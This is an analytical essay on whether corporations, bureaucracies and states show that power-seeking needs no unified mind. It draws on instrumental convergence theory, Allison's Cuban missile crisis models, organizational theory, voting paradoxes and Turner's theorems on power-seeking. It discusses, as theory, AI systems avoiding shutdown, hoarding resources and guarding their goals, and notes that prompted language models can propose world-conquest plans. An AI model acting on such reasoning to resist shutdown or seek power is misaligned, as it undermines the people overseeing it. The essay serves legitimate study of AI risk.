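# Corporations, bureaucracies and states as evidence that power-seeking does not require a unified mind

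## The argument from organizations and the objection it answers

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (what they pursue for its own sake) have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the thesis because, if it holds, an AI system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal. Critics reply that the thesis implicitly assumes a unified agent, with a single consistent set of goals and a single process that chooses its actions based on them. They add that this picture comes from human beings and may not fit machines.

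The argument from organizations answers critics who hold that power-seeking requires a unified mind. An organization is a lasting body of people acting under shared rules and roles, such as a corporation, a government bureau or a state. None of these has a mind in any ordinary sense, yet corporations accumulate capital, bureaus resist closure and states extend their territory. If organizations can seek power without a unified mind, perhaps AI systems can too.

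### The thesis and its standard example

Two papers gave the thesis its usual form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection, acquiring resources and protecting the system's goals from modification.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Any action that leads to shutdown scores very badly against that goal, because the robot cannot play once it is off. It will therefore act to prevent shutdown, although nobody programmed it to fear death. It will also seek more space, time, matter and energy, because these allow more or better chess and its goal does not count the harm to whoever held them before. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,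 complained that a nine-year-old nephew could follow this logic and explain it to friends while very smart people continued to dispute it.

Bostrom (2012) named and defined the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Later writers have concentrated on power, the ability to bring about many different outcomes through resources, authority or control over others.

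The definition leaves room for exceptions. Bostrom's reasoning about survival assumes a goal that reaches some way into the future, and many tasks don't involve one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler gives the example of Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the current sentence. Surviving until next year would not help the system do that, however intelligent it was.

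### The objection that the thesis assumes a unified agent

Critics often object that the thesis pictures AI as both too human and too unified. The first objection is the weaker one. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the goals of evolved creatures come with a coherent sense of self and a deep impulse toward self-preservation, whereas programmed systems have narrow, context-dependent targets. In his report, Drexler traces the problem to the model of the rational agent, which began as an idealization of human decision-making. Theorists removed the human values and limits but kept what Drexler calls a "mind-shaped slot" for whatever makes the decisions.

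This is hard to defend as a reading of Bostrom. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a humanlike inner urge, and pointed out that people file tax returns without having any drive to do so. GreaterWrong's wiki article *Instrumental convergence* makes the same point with air travel. Passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have a separate urge to buy tickets. The chess robot needs some way of telling which actions lead to more chess, but it doesn't need a sense of self.

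The objection about unity is stronger. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) objects that convergence scenarios treat an intelligent agent as "a unitary optimizer", with one overriding goal that determines all the others. People's priorities change with the situation. A hungry person eats without restraint and remembers the diet later, and the crack of a twig turns an approach into an escape. Heylighen argues that this inconsistency is useful because competing values restrain the extreme solutions that any one of them would favor. An agent built this way might never pursue a single aim far enough to benefit from hoarding resources.

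Drexler argues that a collection of rational AI services need not behave as one rational agent. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents (a utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome), and rational agents who interact can end up with a result that they all like less than some available alternative. An outsider can also choose between competing agents, but a model that treats the group as one agent leaves out this option. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) adds that Bostrom's thesis holds only for systems that act on final goals, not for those that merely reason about them, and that many discussions drop this condition.

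Among the thesis's defenders, Omohundro at least argues for unity rather than assuming it. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards, and rivals can take its money. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it maximized a single utility function. Bostrom was less concerned about a related flaw, incoherent beliefs about probability, and noted that an agent who never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by them.

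In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". This answers critics who think the thesis needs one simple obsession like chess, but it does not answer Heylighen, whose agents have values that take over from one another as the situation changes. Even ten million goals are consistent if one process weighs them all against each other.

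### The argument from organizations, step by step

The argument tries to get around this dispute by pointing at cases. Its steps are these:

1. Corporations, bureaucracies and states are not unified agents.
2. They nevertheless acquire resources, resist dissolution and expand.
3. They do so because power is useful for many different aims.
4. Therefore instrumental convergence does not require a unified agent.

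The conclusion is only that power-seeking does not require a unified mind, so one clear case would establish it, even if most organizations turned out to be modest and short-lived. But a clear case is harder to find than it looks, because "unified" covers at least three different properties.

One meaning of "unified mind" is a single consciousness. Organizations plainly lack one, but this does not help the argument, because consciousness was never part of the reasoning about the chess robot.

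Another kind of unity is having a single consistent set of goals. Organizations vary in this respect. For decades the United States government supported the price of tobacco while paying for campaigns against smoking, which no agent with consistent goals would do. By contrast, a small firm whose owner cares only about profit may be quite consistent.

The last is having a single decision process. Most organizations formally have one, such as a board or a cabinet, but make many of their decisions elsewhere.

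A system can have persistent goals without having a single mind. Bostrom imagined software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and download skills until the population resembles a "functional soup", and suggested that an observer might do better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. The soup would have no single mind, and possibly no single place where decisions were made, but goals would persist in it. In 2012, then, Bostrom had already dropped much of the requirement for unity but kept unity of goals. A company with ten thousand employees and one steady aim therefore does not answer the unity objection. The argument needs organizations that seek power even though their goals conflict or they have no single process for choosing among them.

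### Which step each critic attacks

Anyone who regards a corporation or a state as a single agent will reject the opening claim that organizations lack unity. Omohundro's chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* leans toward this view when it extends the chess robot's drives to corporations and political groups with simplistic goals. On that reading, a power-seeking corporation is further evidence that unified agents seek power, but it doesn't show that power-seeking can occur without unity.

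The claim that organizations acquire, resist and expand may rest on a biased sample, since firms fail and agencies close all the time but people mostly notice the survivors. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, raises a different objection, about the scale of what organizations do. She argues that the standard case for AI catastrophe, applied to corporations, would predict disasters that have not happened.

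Drexler's objection to the explanation seems to be the most serious problem for the argument. His 2019 report accepts that entities in the global economy pursue all of Bostrom's convergent goals today. But Drexler calls these pursuits "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light. They come from local incentives, as when a software product survives because it is useful to its customers, and no agent need have planned the overall result. Seeing a will behind them would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. Power-seeking means choosing actions because they increase or preserve power, so an organization that grew by luck, or because its rivals died off, has not sought power. The seeking may also happen inside the organization, among managers who want larger departments, and the critic may regard each manager as unified enough. In either case the organization would display the behavior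 in the argument's second step without supporting the explanation in its third.

Other critics could accept the whole argument about organizations but deny that it extends to AI. Heylighen holds that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, with no drive of their own toward self-preservation or dominance. Organizations consist of people, who do have such drives. Perhaps a ministry seeks a larger budget only because its staff want one. Drexler shares much of Heylighen's view, but warns in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that language models learn from text by and about people who pursue power, and can reproduce that pattern when the context prompts it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of the 2019 report, Drexler notes that a suitable prompt is enough to get such a model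 to propose plans for world conquest.

### How much power

Suppose the argument succeeded at every step. It would still not show how much power an agent without unity would go after. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's definition joins, and adds a stronger one that the argument for AI catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: certain things would increase the chance of an agent's final goal coming about, for a wide range of goals and situations.
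- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. Even if certain of getting away with it, Thorstad would not rob a bank, because of concern for the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Most people like to receive a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly because the prospect is unappealing.

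Organizations add little to the case for Goal Realization, which few people dispute because money and legal authority obviously help a firm or a ministry do whatever it is trying to do. They matter more for Goal Pursuit. Thorstad mentions, but sets aside, the worry that arguments from the usefulness of power to its pursuit often assume agents that optimize their goals, roughly in the sense of maximizing expected utility. The argument from organizations could contribute most by showing that the inference can survive without this assumption. It would show this if some organizations pursue power, for the reason given in the argument's third step, without consistently optimizing anything.

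Organizations provide only weak evidence about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. States have conquered continents and killed millions of people, but no organization has permanently disempowered humanity, and few if any have had a realistic chance to. Their record is therefore weak evidence that they would hold back given the chance, and their ordinary empire-building is weak evidence that an agent would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity.

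In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much in general, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and corporations and states almost never have that chance. Bostrom, too, conceded that competition among agents of similar strength complicates the reasons for acquiring resources, and may sometimes make acquiring more of them not worthwhile. The evidence from organizations therefore comes mostly from competitive conditions, where the claim predicts least. Anyone who extends that evidence to an AI system without serious rivals is relying on theory, including the theorems on power-seeking that Thorstad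 also criticizes.

### A short history of the comparison

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty for its soul, magistrates for its joints and reward and punishment for its nerves. The book also makes a claim about human beings that is close to instrumental convergence. People keep seeking more power, Hobbes thought, and not always out of greed, because they need more of it to secure the means to live well that they already have. But Hobbes fits the argument from organizations poorly, because his state is unified by its sovereign. In *Leviathan* a multitude becomes one person only when a single representative, whether a monarch or an assembly, acts for all of its members.

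In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), called bureaus, armies, laboratories and corporations machines of flesh and blood. He argued that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little what the cogs are made of. He worried that people would hand their decisions to such machines without having asked them the right questions, which is closer to the problem of badly chosen goals than to the problem of power-seeking.

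In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison between companies and AI to criticize people who worry about AI. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave this way, pursuing growth without being able to step back and ask whether the goal is worth it, and that their founders' fear of superintelligence is a projection of their own style of capitalism. He may well be right about where the fear comes from, but that doesn't settle whether the fear is correct, and a defender of the argument from organizations could accept his entire description of companies.

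Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, extended the comparison to bureaucracies and markets in "Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences" (2022). According to *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on Danzig's ideas, all three are human inventions for processing information at speeds and volumes beyond any individual. They reduce the world to narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices) and find patterns without understanding causes. Danzig concludes that intelligent machines will need the kind of supervision that employers give staff, with probation, audits, promotion and removal, rather than the one-time certification that is enough for industrial equipment. Markets fit the comparison least well, because a market has no leader or common purpose, while a bureaucracy usually has both, at least officially.

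In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman draws on Hobbes to describe states and corporations as artificial agents that people built to outlast and outperform individuals. He treats AI as a further step in a transfer of control that began centuries ago. Lawyers have since begun to study corporations managed by AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the goals of such a company will generally match those of its high-level AI managers. It also argues from instrumental convergence that a company that needs resources for its goals has a reason to obey the law, because a court can take resources away. Omohundro and Bostrom did not emphasize this implication.

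## How an organization decides without a single mind

The argument from organizations starts from the claim that corporations, bureaucracies and states are not unified agents. In everyday speech, people talk as though each were one person, saying that Washington wants a treaty or that a company has decided to leave a market. Political scientists and economists have spent decades studying how much this shorthand omits.

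### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. In the best-known study, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the blockade in three ways, each based on a different view of what a government is.

In the rational actor model, a nation is a single decision-maker with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. An analyst explains an action by finding the goal that makes it the best choice. Most accounts of the Cuban missile crisis took this form. In this kind of explanation, Kennedy's advisers weighed six responses: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. They chose the blockade because it was firmer than inaction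 and less provocative than an attack. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and any clash would be at sea near Florida, where the US Navy was far stronger.

In the organizational process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organizations, and what it does is mostly the output of their routines. Leaders can choose only among the things those routines are able to deliver. Allison found the effects at every stage of the crisis:

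- **Discovery.** On October 4 officials approved a flight over western Cuba by a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, but the flight that found the missiles took place only on October 14. In between, the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones, while the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) fought over whose pilots should fly. In the end Air Force pilots had to train on the CIA's planes.
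- **Options.** Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners offered a bombardment of some 500 sorties instead, and said that nothing smaller could guarantee success because the missiles were "mobile". Civilian experts looked into this a week later and found that moving them would take six days. By then the blockade was under way.
- **Execution.** Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba, which would give Khrushchev more time to think. From the place where sailors boarded the first ship, Allison infers that the Navy left the line where it was, though this reconstruction is partly guesswork.

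The bargaining model, which Allison called "bureaucratic politics", drops the assumption that leaders form a team. Each holds a different job and sees a different problem. Kennedy had told the public that there was no evidence of offensive missiles in Cuba, and took their arrival as a personal betrayal. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought at first that they changed little, because a missile is just as deadly wherever it is launched from. The military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro. The blockade prevailed partly because McNamara, the president's brother Robert and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined in supporting it, and the president trusted them more than he trusted the people who wanted an air strike. The Air Force's mistaken estimate also helped. Allison's general proposition is that "action does not presuppose intention", meaning that what a government does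 can result from many people's moves without matching anyone's plan.

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticize all three of Allison's models. They call his chapters on routines "pioneering efforts", but argue that simple routines can combine into complex behavior that is hard to predict. They also think he dwells too much on how routines constrain a government, and doubt that the United States could have carried out the blockade well without them. They criticize the other two models by pointing out that a rational actor can have many goals, so a government that wants several things isn't necessarily divided, and that officials who quarrel may share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. Kennedy had also appointed his advisers and could dismiss them, so it isn't clear why he would have needed to bargain with them. Bendor and Hammond read Allison's own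 evidence as showing that one man made the decision and got the option he favored. They pass rather quickly over Kennedy's early preference for an air strike, but he had changed his mind by the time he chose. Allison later turned his paper into a book, *Essence of Decision*, and Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that even the revised edition of 1999 left some of the conceptual problems unsolved.

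The blockade decision is therefore a doubtful example of a government without unity. The ten-day delay and the friction with the Navy are better examples, because in both cases the government did not do what the president wanted. They also bear more directly on power. Allison writes about the quarrel over the U-2s that "vigorous organizations are imperialistic", and describes the Air Force as having a list of things to avoid, including a budget that fails to grow and a smaller share of military spending. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of the total, and the service protested loudly.

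In these examples, though, the Air Force seeks power, not the United States government as a whole. A critic could say that the power-seeker is still unified, but is an armed service rather than the state. Whether that objection works depends on how unified the Air Force is.

### Goals that take turns

Allison thought an organization was not very unified, for a reason he took from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by Richard Cyert and James March. They treated a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. A sales department would like many product varieties delivered quickly, while a production department would like long, steady runs of a few. Cyert and March argued that real firms seldom settle such conflicts with a single calculation of profit, as firms do in standard economic theory. Each department aims for an acceptable level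 on its own target, and managers attend to whichever target the firm is currently missing. Managers speed up deliveries when customers complain and go back to smoothing production when costs rise, often without asking whether the two remedies are compatible.

An organization can pursue conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time, which Cyert and March called sequential attention to goals. This produces what they called a quasi-resolution of conflict, in which the disagreement persists but rarely reaches a crisis. Allison applied the idea to the Air Force's list of things to avoid, which he saw as a fairly stable truce among competing aims, without a single ranking of them behind it.

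This closely resembles the agents in Heylighen's argument against instrumental convergence, whose values take over from one another as the situation changes. Heylighen expected such agents to restrain themselves, but Cyert and March's theory gives a reason to expect the opposite, at least about resources. They noticed that firms usually hold more resources than they need. This surplus, which they called organizational slack, keeps the coalition together by letting managers satisfy demands that would conflict if resources were scarcer. A divided organization would then have a motive for growth that a unified agent lacks, because with surplus resources its members can avoid having to settle their disagreements.

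There is less evidence that firms attend to goals one at a time than the theory's reputation suggests. In a 2012 dissertation on the car industry, *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, Hu noted that empirical studies of how firms divide their attention had covered at most two goals.

### The garbage can

A firm that pursues its goals one at a time still has identifiable goals. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described organizations that often do not, drawing on studies of universities, which they called "organized anarchies". Members of such an organization have vague and inconsistent preferences, do not understand well how it gets its results, and take part in its decisions only intermittently.

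In an organized anarchy, problems, solutions, participants, and occasions when somebody expects a decision come and go more or less independently of one another. A solution can come before the problem, as when someone with a computer to sell looks for a problem it could solve. Each occasion for a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at hand, and the outcome depends heavily on what else is around at the time.

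Cohen and colleagues built a computer simulation of this with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. Each problem attached to a choice adds to the energy needed to make that choice. In every period, decision-makers put their energy into whichever available choice is closest to completion, and problems move toward such choices too.

In the simulation, under a moderate workload, each problem needs 2.2 units of energy, so a choice with three problems attached needs 6.6. If all ten participants work on it for one period, they supply 3.3 effective units, half of what it needs. If two of the problems then move to another choice, the requirement falls to 2.2, which is less than the energy already supplied. The organization therefore makes its decision with two of the three original problems still unsolved.

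Cohen and colleagues thought the model described part of almost every organization, part of the time, but they did not claim that any organization ran entirely like this. One that did would have neither consistent goals nor a single decision process.

It is harder to say whether an organization that fits the garbage can model could seek power. Nothing in the simulation represents power, and universities are not usually cited as examples of ruthless expansion. But a request for more money or staff can be offered as a solution to nearly any problem, so it might come up in many decisions. The organization could then grow because resources are useful for so many purposes, even if nobody had a plan for the organization as a whole. It is less clear whether that growth would count as power-seeking, because power-seeking involves a choice and it may be hard to identify anyone who made it.

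### Boards that contradict themselves

Messy procedures are not the only source of inconsistency. A small group of clear-headed people who vote honestly can produce it as well.

Imagine a company board with three members, Adams, Baker and Cole, who must decide what to do with a surplus. They can build a factory, pay a dividend or repay debt, and they rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
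|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Factory | Dividend | Debt |
| Baker | Dividend | Debt | Factory |
| Cole | Debt | Factory | Dividend |

Adams and Cole prefer the factory to the dividend, so the factory wins that vote two to one. Adams and Baker prefer the dividend to repaying debt, and Baker and Cole prefer repaying debt to the factory. Although each member's ranking is consistent, the board's is circular. It ranks the factory above the dividend, the dividend above repaying debt, and repaying debt above the factory.

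Omohundro's agent that travels in circles between three cities has the same flaw. Bendor and Hammond note that a unitary rational government would never have this flaw. In practice a board ends the cycle by voting on two options first and then on the winner against the third. The option held back from the first vote then always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome. If the dividend and the debt go first, the dividend beats the debt and then loses to the factory.

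The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. With three or more options, any method that always yields a consistent group ranking must either make one person a dictator or break one of a few modest requirements, such as respecting a preference that everybody shares. Political scientists disagree about how often real committees run into cycles.

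The board can still want more money despite the cycle. Suppose someone offers it an extra million dollars with no conditions, and each member thinks that any of the three uses would be better than nothing. All three will vote to accept. Because money would serve any of these uses, the board consistently prefers more of it, even without a consistent view of how to spend it. A critic can still answer that Adams, Baker and Cole are each unified agents, and that their agreement fully explains the board's preference.

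Judgments about facts can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the board is considering buying a smaller rival. All three members agree that it should if, and only if, the price is fair and the company can afford the loan.

| Member | Is the price fair? | Can we afford the loan? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

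A majority of the board believes the price is fair, and a majority believes the company can afford the loan. Every member agrees that the purchase would be justified if both were true, yet a majority votes against it. The board's positions are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it grew out of a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

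### Groups that correct themselves

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version of the result. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of views from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every proposition by the same rule, based only on the members' views on that proposition. When the agenda contains premises and a conclusion linked as in the board's case, every such procedure will sometimes leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete judgments.

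A group that wants to be consistent cannot always follow the majority on every question. The board could vote only on the price and the loan, and let those votes decide whether to buy the rival. It would then buy the rival even though two of its three members think it should not. Or it could take provisional votes, check them against one another and its earlier decisions, and reconsider any that conflict.

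In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group which does this reliably is an agent in its own right, meaning roughly that it has some picture of its surroundings, has goals, and acts on the two together in a reasonably consistent way. The board that buys the rival has a view on the purchase that most of its members reject, although the board's views still depend entirely on what its members think and do. An outsider therefore cannot predict the board just by asking what most members believe about each question, and will often do better to treat the board as one agent that reasons from its commitments.

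If List and Pettit are right, the first step of the argument from organizations is partly false for well-run corporations. Such a corporation is unified in the sense that its goals are consistent. It does not have a single consciousness, and List has argued separately that no group agent does. It also need not have a single decision process, since the engineers might settle one premise and the finance department another, with a rule to combine their answers. But Bostrom kept consistency of goals when he dropped most of the other requirements for unity, and critics such as Heylighen say AI systems may lack it. A power-seeking corporation with consistent goals is therefore weaker evidence that power-seeking does not require unity.

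How much weaker depends on how far the correction reaches. A group can repair only the inconsistencies that somebody notices, and a contradiction between two departments may never come before the same people. Sequential attention helps keep contradictory policies apart. The United States could maintain contradictory tobacco policies for so long because different officials and committees looked after each one. List and Pettit's description fits a board of directors much better than the levels below it, where routines like the Navy's govern the work.

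It is hard to find clear examples for the argument from organizations. Organized anarchies are clearly disunified but do not obviously seek power, while a disciplined corporation may seek it very effectively and be only partly disunified. The best examples fall between these, such as Allison's Air Force, which defended its budget year after year because people inside it kept a truce without reconciling their aims.

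### Are smarter organizations less coherent?

Organizations may become more coherent as they become more capable, meaning that their behavior better fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. If so, organizations that are only partly coherent would matter less and less. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, made a rough attempt to test this in a survey that also covered animals, people and AI models.

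Four volunteers together listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as corporations, governments and charities. Five other volunteers ranked these by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence had to consider how well an entity's behavior could be explained as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". All the volunteers had doctorates or were working toward them, most had research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning, and none knew the hypothesis.

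The organizations ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent, and the same was true of living creatures and AI models. Taken at face value, this supports the claim that capable organizations are not unified. It also counts against Omohundro's expectation that more capable systems will remove their inconsistencies.

Sohl-Dickstein's survey is weak evidence for several reasons. The intelligence raters largely agreed with one another, but the coherence raters differed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the question in different ways. People may also mistake a plan they can't follow for incoherence, which will happen more often with cleverer entities. Critics added that the way the volunteers chose the organizations could have produced the pattern by itself. If institutions become well known by being either very intelligent or very coherent, a list of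 well-known institutions will leave out those that are neither, and the two qualities will appear negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among institutions generally. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot whose results were suggestive. For AI models, researchers have since replaced such rankings with direct measurements, published in 2026.

The criticism most relevant to power is that coherence, judged this way, is a poor guide to how much influence an entity has over its surroundings. The United States Congress may be less coherent than an ant colony, but it can raise taxes and fund wars. Sohl-Dickstein partly conceded this, suggesting that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An organization with ten times another's capability and a quarter of its coherence would still be two and a half times as effective.

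Splitting up a decision process does not always waste effort. Bendor and Hammond cite the US Navy's Polaris missile program, in which several teams worked independently on the same key component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With three teams that each have a 50 percent chance, the result is 87.5 percent. The Polaris teams shared a goal, however, so the example shows only that an organization can function without a single process.

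Sohl-Dickstein hoped that somebody would replace the rankings with a more objective measure, such as the share of an organization's money, staff or time that goes to activities not directly linked to its mission. In a footnote, he raised the problem of how to classify fundraising. A charity that devoted most of its effort to raising money would look highly coherent if fundraising counted as part of the mission, and badly incoherent if it did not.

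## Whether the theorems on power-seeking require a single goal

AI researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence in mathematical theorems. These theorems matter to the argument from organizations because their assumptions are explicit. If the proofs work only for an agent with one consistent set of goals, the critics are right about the theory, and the growth of corporations and states needs another explanation. The best-known theorem does assume such an agent. A later generalization replaces that assumption with a different condition, which some organizations fail to meet.

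### Why most goals favor the branch with more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent follows whichever policy (a rule for choosing an action in every state) collects the most reward over time.

Suppose the agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads only to outcome A. The right branch lets the agent choose among B, C and D. The agent stays permanently in whichever outcome it reaches.

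Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions, if it always acted optimally:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onward, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right branch has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

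The proof that most reward functions favor the right branch relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes A the best outcome, exchanging A's reward with B's makes B the best, and the agent should go right. Exchanging A's reward with C's or D's has the same effect, so each reward function that favors the left branch corresponds to three that favor the right. Four different rewards can be distributed over four outcomes in 24 ways, of which 6 favor left and 18 favor right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the rearranged reward functions, and prove that a branch cannot lose the vote if, roughly speaking, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the other branch offers.

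These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, like A, so a patient agent will avoid it under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, escaping a nearby ghost is optimal under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

However, the most powerful option is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states. The agent can reach three final outcomes from the first state but only two of them from the second, so the first has more power (3/4 against 2/3). Yet moving to the second is better two times in three, because going through the first would be a detour.

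This theorem supports the critics' objection, since its agent has one reward function and pursues it perfectly. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained AI systems are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to generalize.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. In its framework, a decision process takes a parameter as input and produces a probability for each outcome. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else whose parts can be rearranged.

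A process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement of its parameter makes the second set more likely than the first whenever the original parameter makes the first more likely than the second. If *n* different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same parameter twice, then at least *n* times as many versions of any parameter favor the second set as favor the first, because each version that favors the first yields *n* others that favor the second.

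Very different processes pass this test. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry or an apple), an agent that maximizes utility is retargetable from death to the fruit, and so is an agent that minimizes it. A less demanding agent chooses at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, this agent always survives when death is worth 0 and survives half the time otherwise, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. Turner and Tadepalli also include a process with no utilities, which takes a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one.

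A process that always chooses death, whatever its input, is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call this process "stubborn", and their theorems imply nothing about whether it tends to seek power.

The definition therefore requires a decision process to respond to its input, but not to have consistent goals, make its decisions in a single place, or try to find the best option. It also requires some competence. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores much better, is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, partly because people want systems they can direct toward many different tasks.

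The process must also respond to outcomes, not just to immediate actions. Suppose four of the five actions available at the start of the game were fatal and only climbing down a ladder was safe. A process that could be retargeted only among actions would tend to choose one of the four fatal ones, because there are more of them. A bureau that follows its rulebook regardless of where the rules lead could fail in the same way.

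Whether an organization is retargetable also depends on which input is considered. Allison's account of the blockade suggests that President Kennedy's wishes had only a weak effect on the Navy's routines, though the wishes of admirals may have had a much stronger one.

### A committee at the fork

A committee can face the same fork as the single agent. Suppose it has three members, each of whom ranks A, B, C and D at random, independently of the others. Suppose also that its voting rule settles ties by lot and treats the four outcomes alike, so that swapping two outcomes in every member's ranking also swaps them in the result.

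By symmetry, each outcome then has a 25 percent chance of winning, so the committee takes the right branch 75 percent of the time, as often as a single agent with a random ranking. This holds even if majority preferences form a cycle, because a rule that treats the outcomes alike cannot pick A more often than B. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the three rankings together are the parameter, and swapping A with B, C or D gives the three rearrangements. A chair who always held A back for the final vote would break the symmetry.

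Now make A the default, and require unanimity to leave it. The committee goes right only if all three members prefer some particular outcome to A. The chance that all three prefer B to A is (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or 1/8, and the same holds for C and D, which gives 3/8 in total. But this counts some cases twice. The chance that every member prefers both B and C to A is (1/3)<sup>3</sup>, or 1/27, and there are three such pairs to subtract. The cases in which every member puts A last, which have a chance of (1/4)<sup>3</sup>, or 1/64, then have to go back in. The committee leaves A with a chance of

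3/8 − 3/27 + 1/64 ≈ 0.28

The members are just as divided as before, but vetoes have cut the chance of taking the larger branch from 75 to 28 percent. The effect grows with the size of the committee:

| Members with a veto | Chance of leaving A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 8% |

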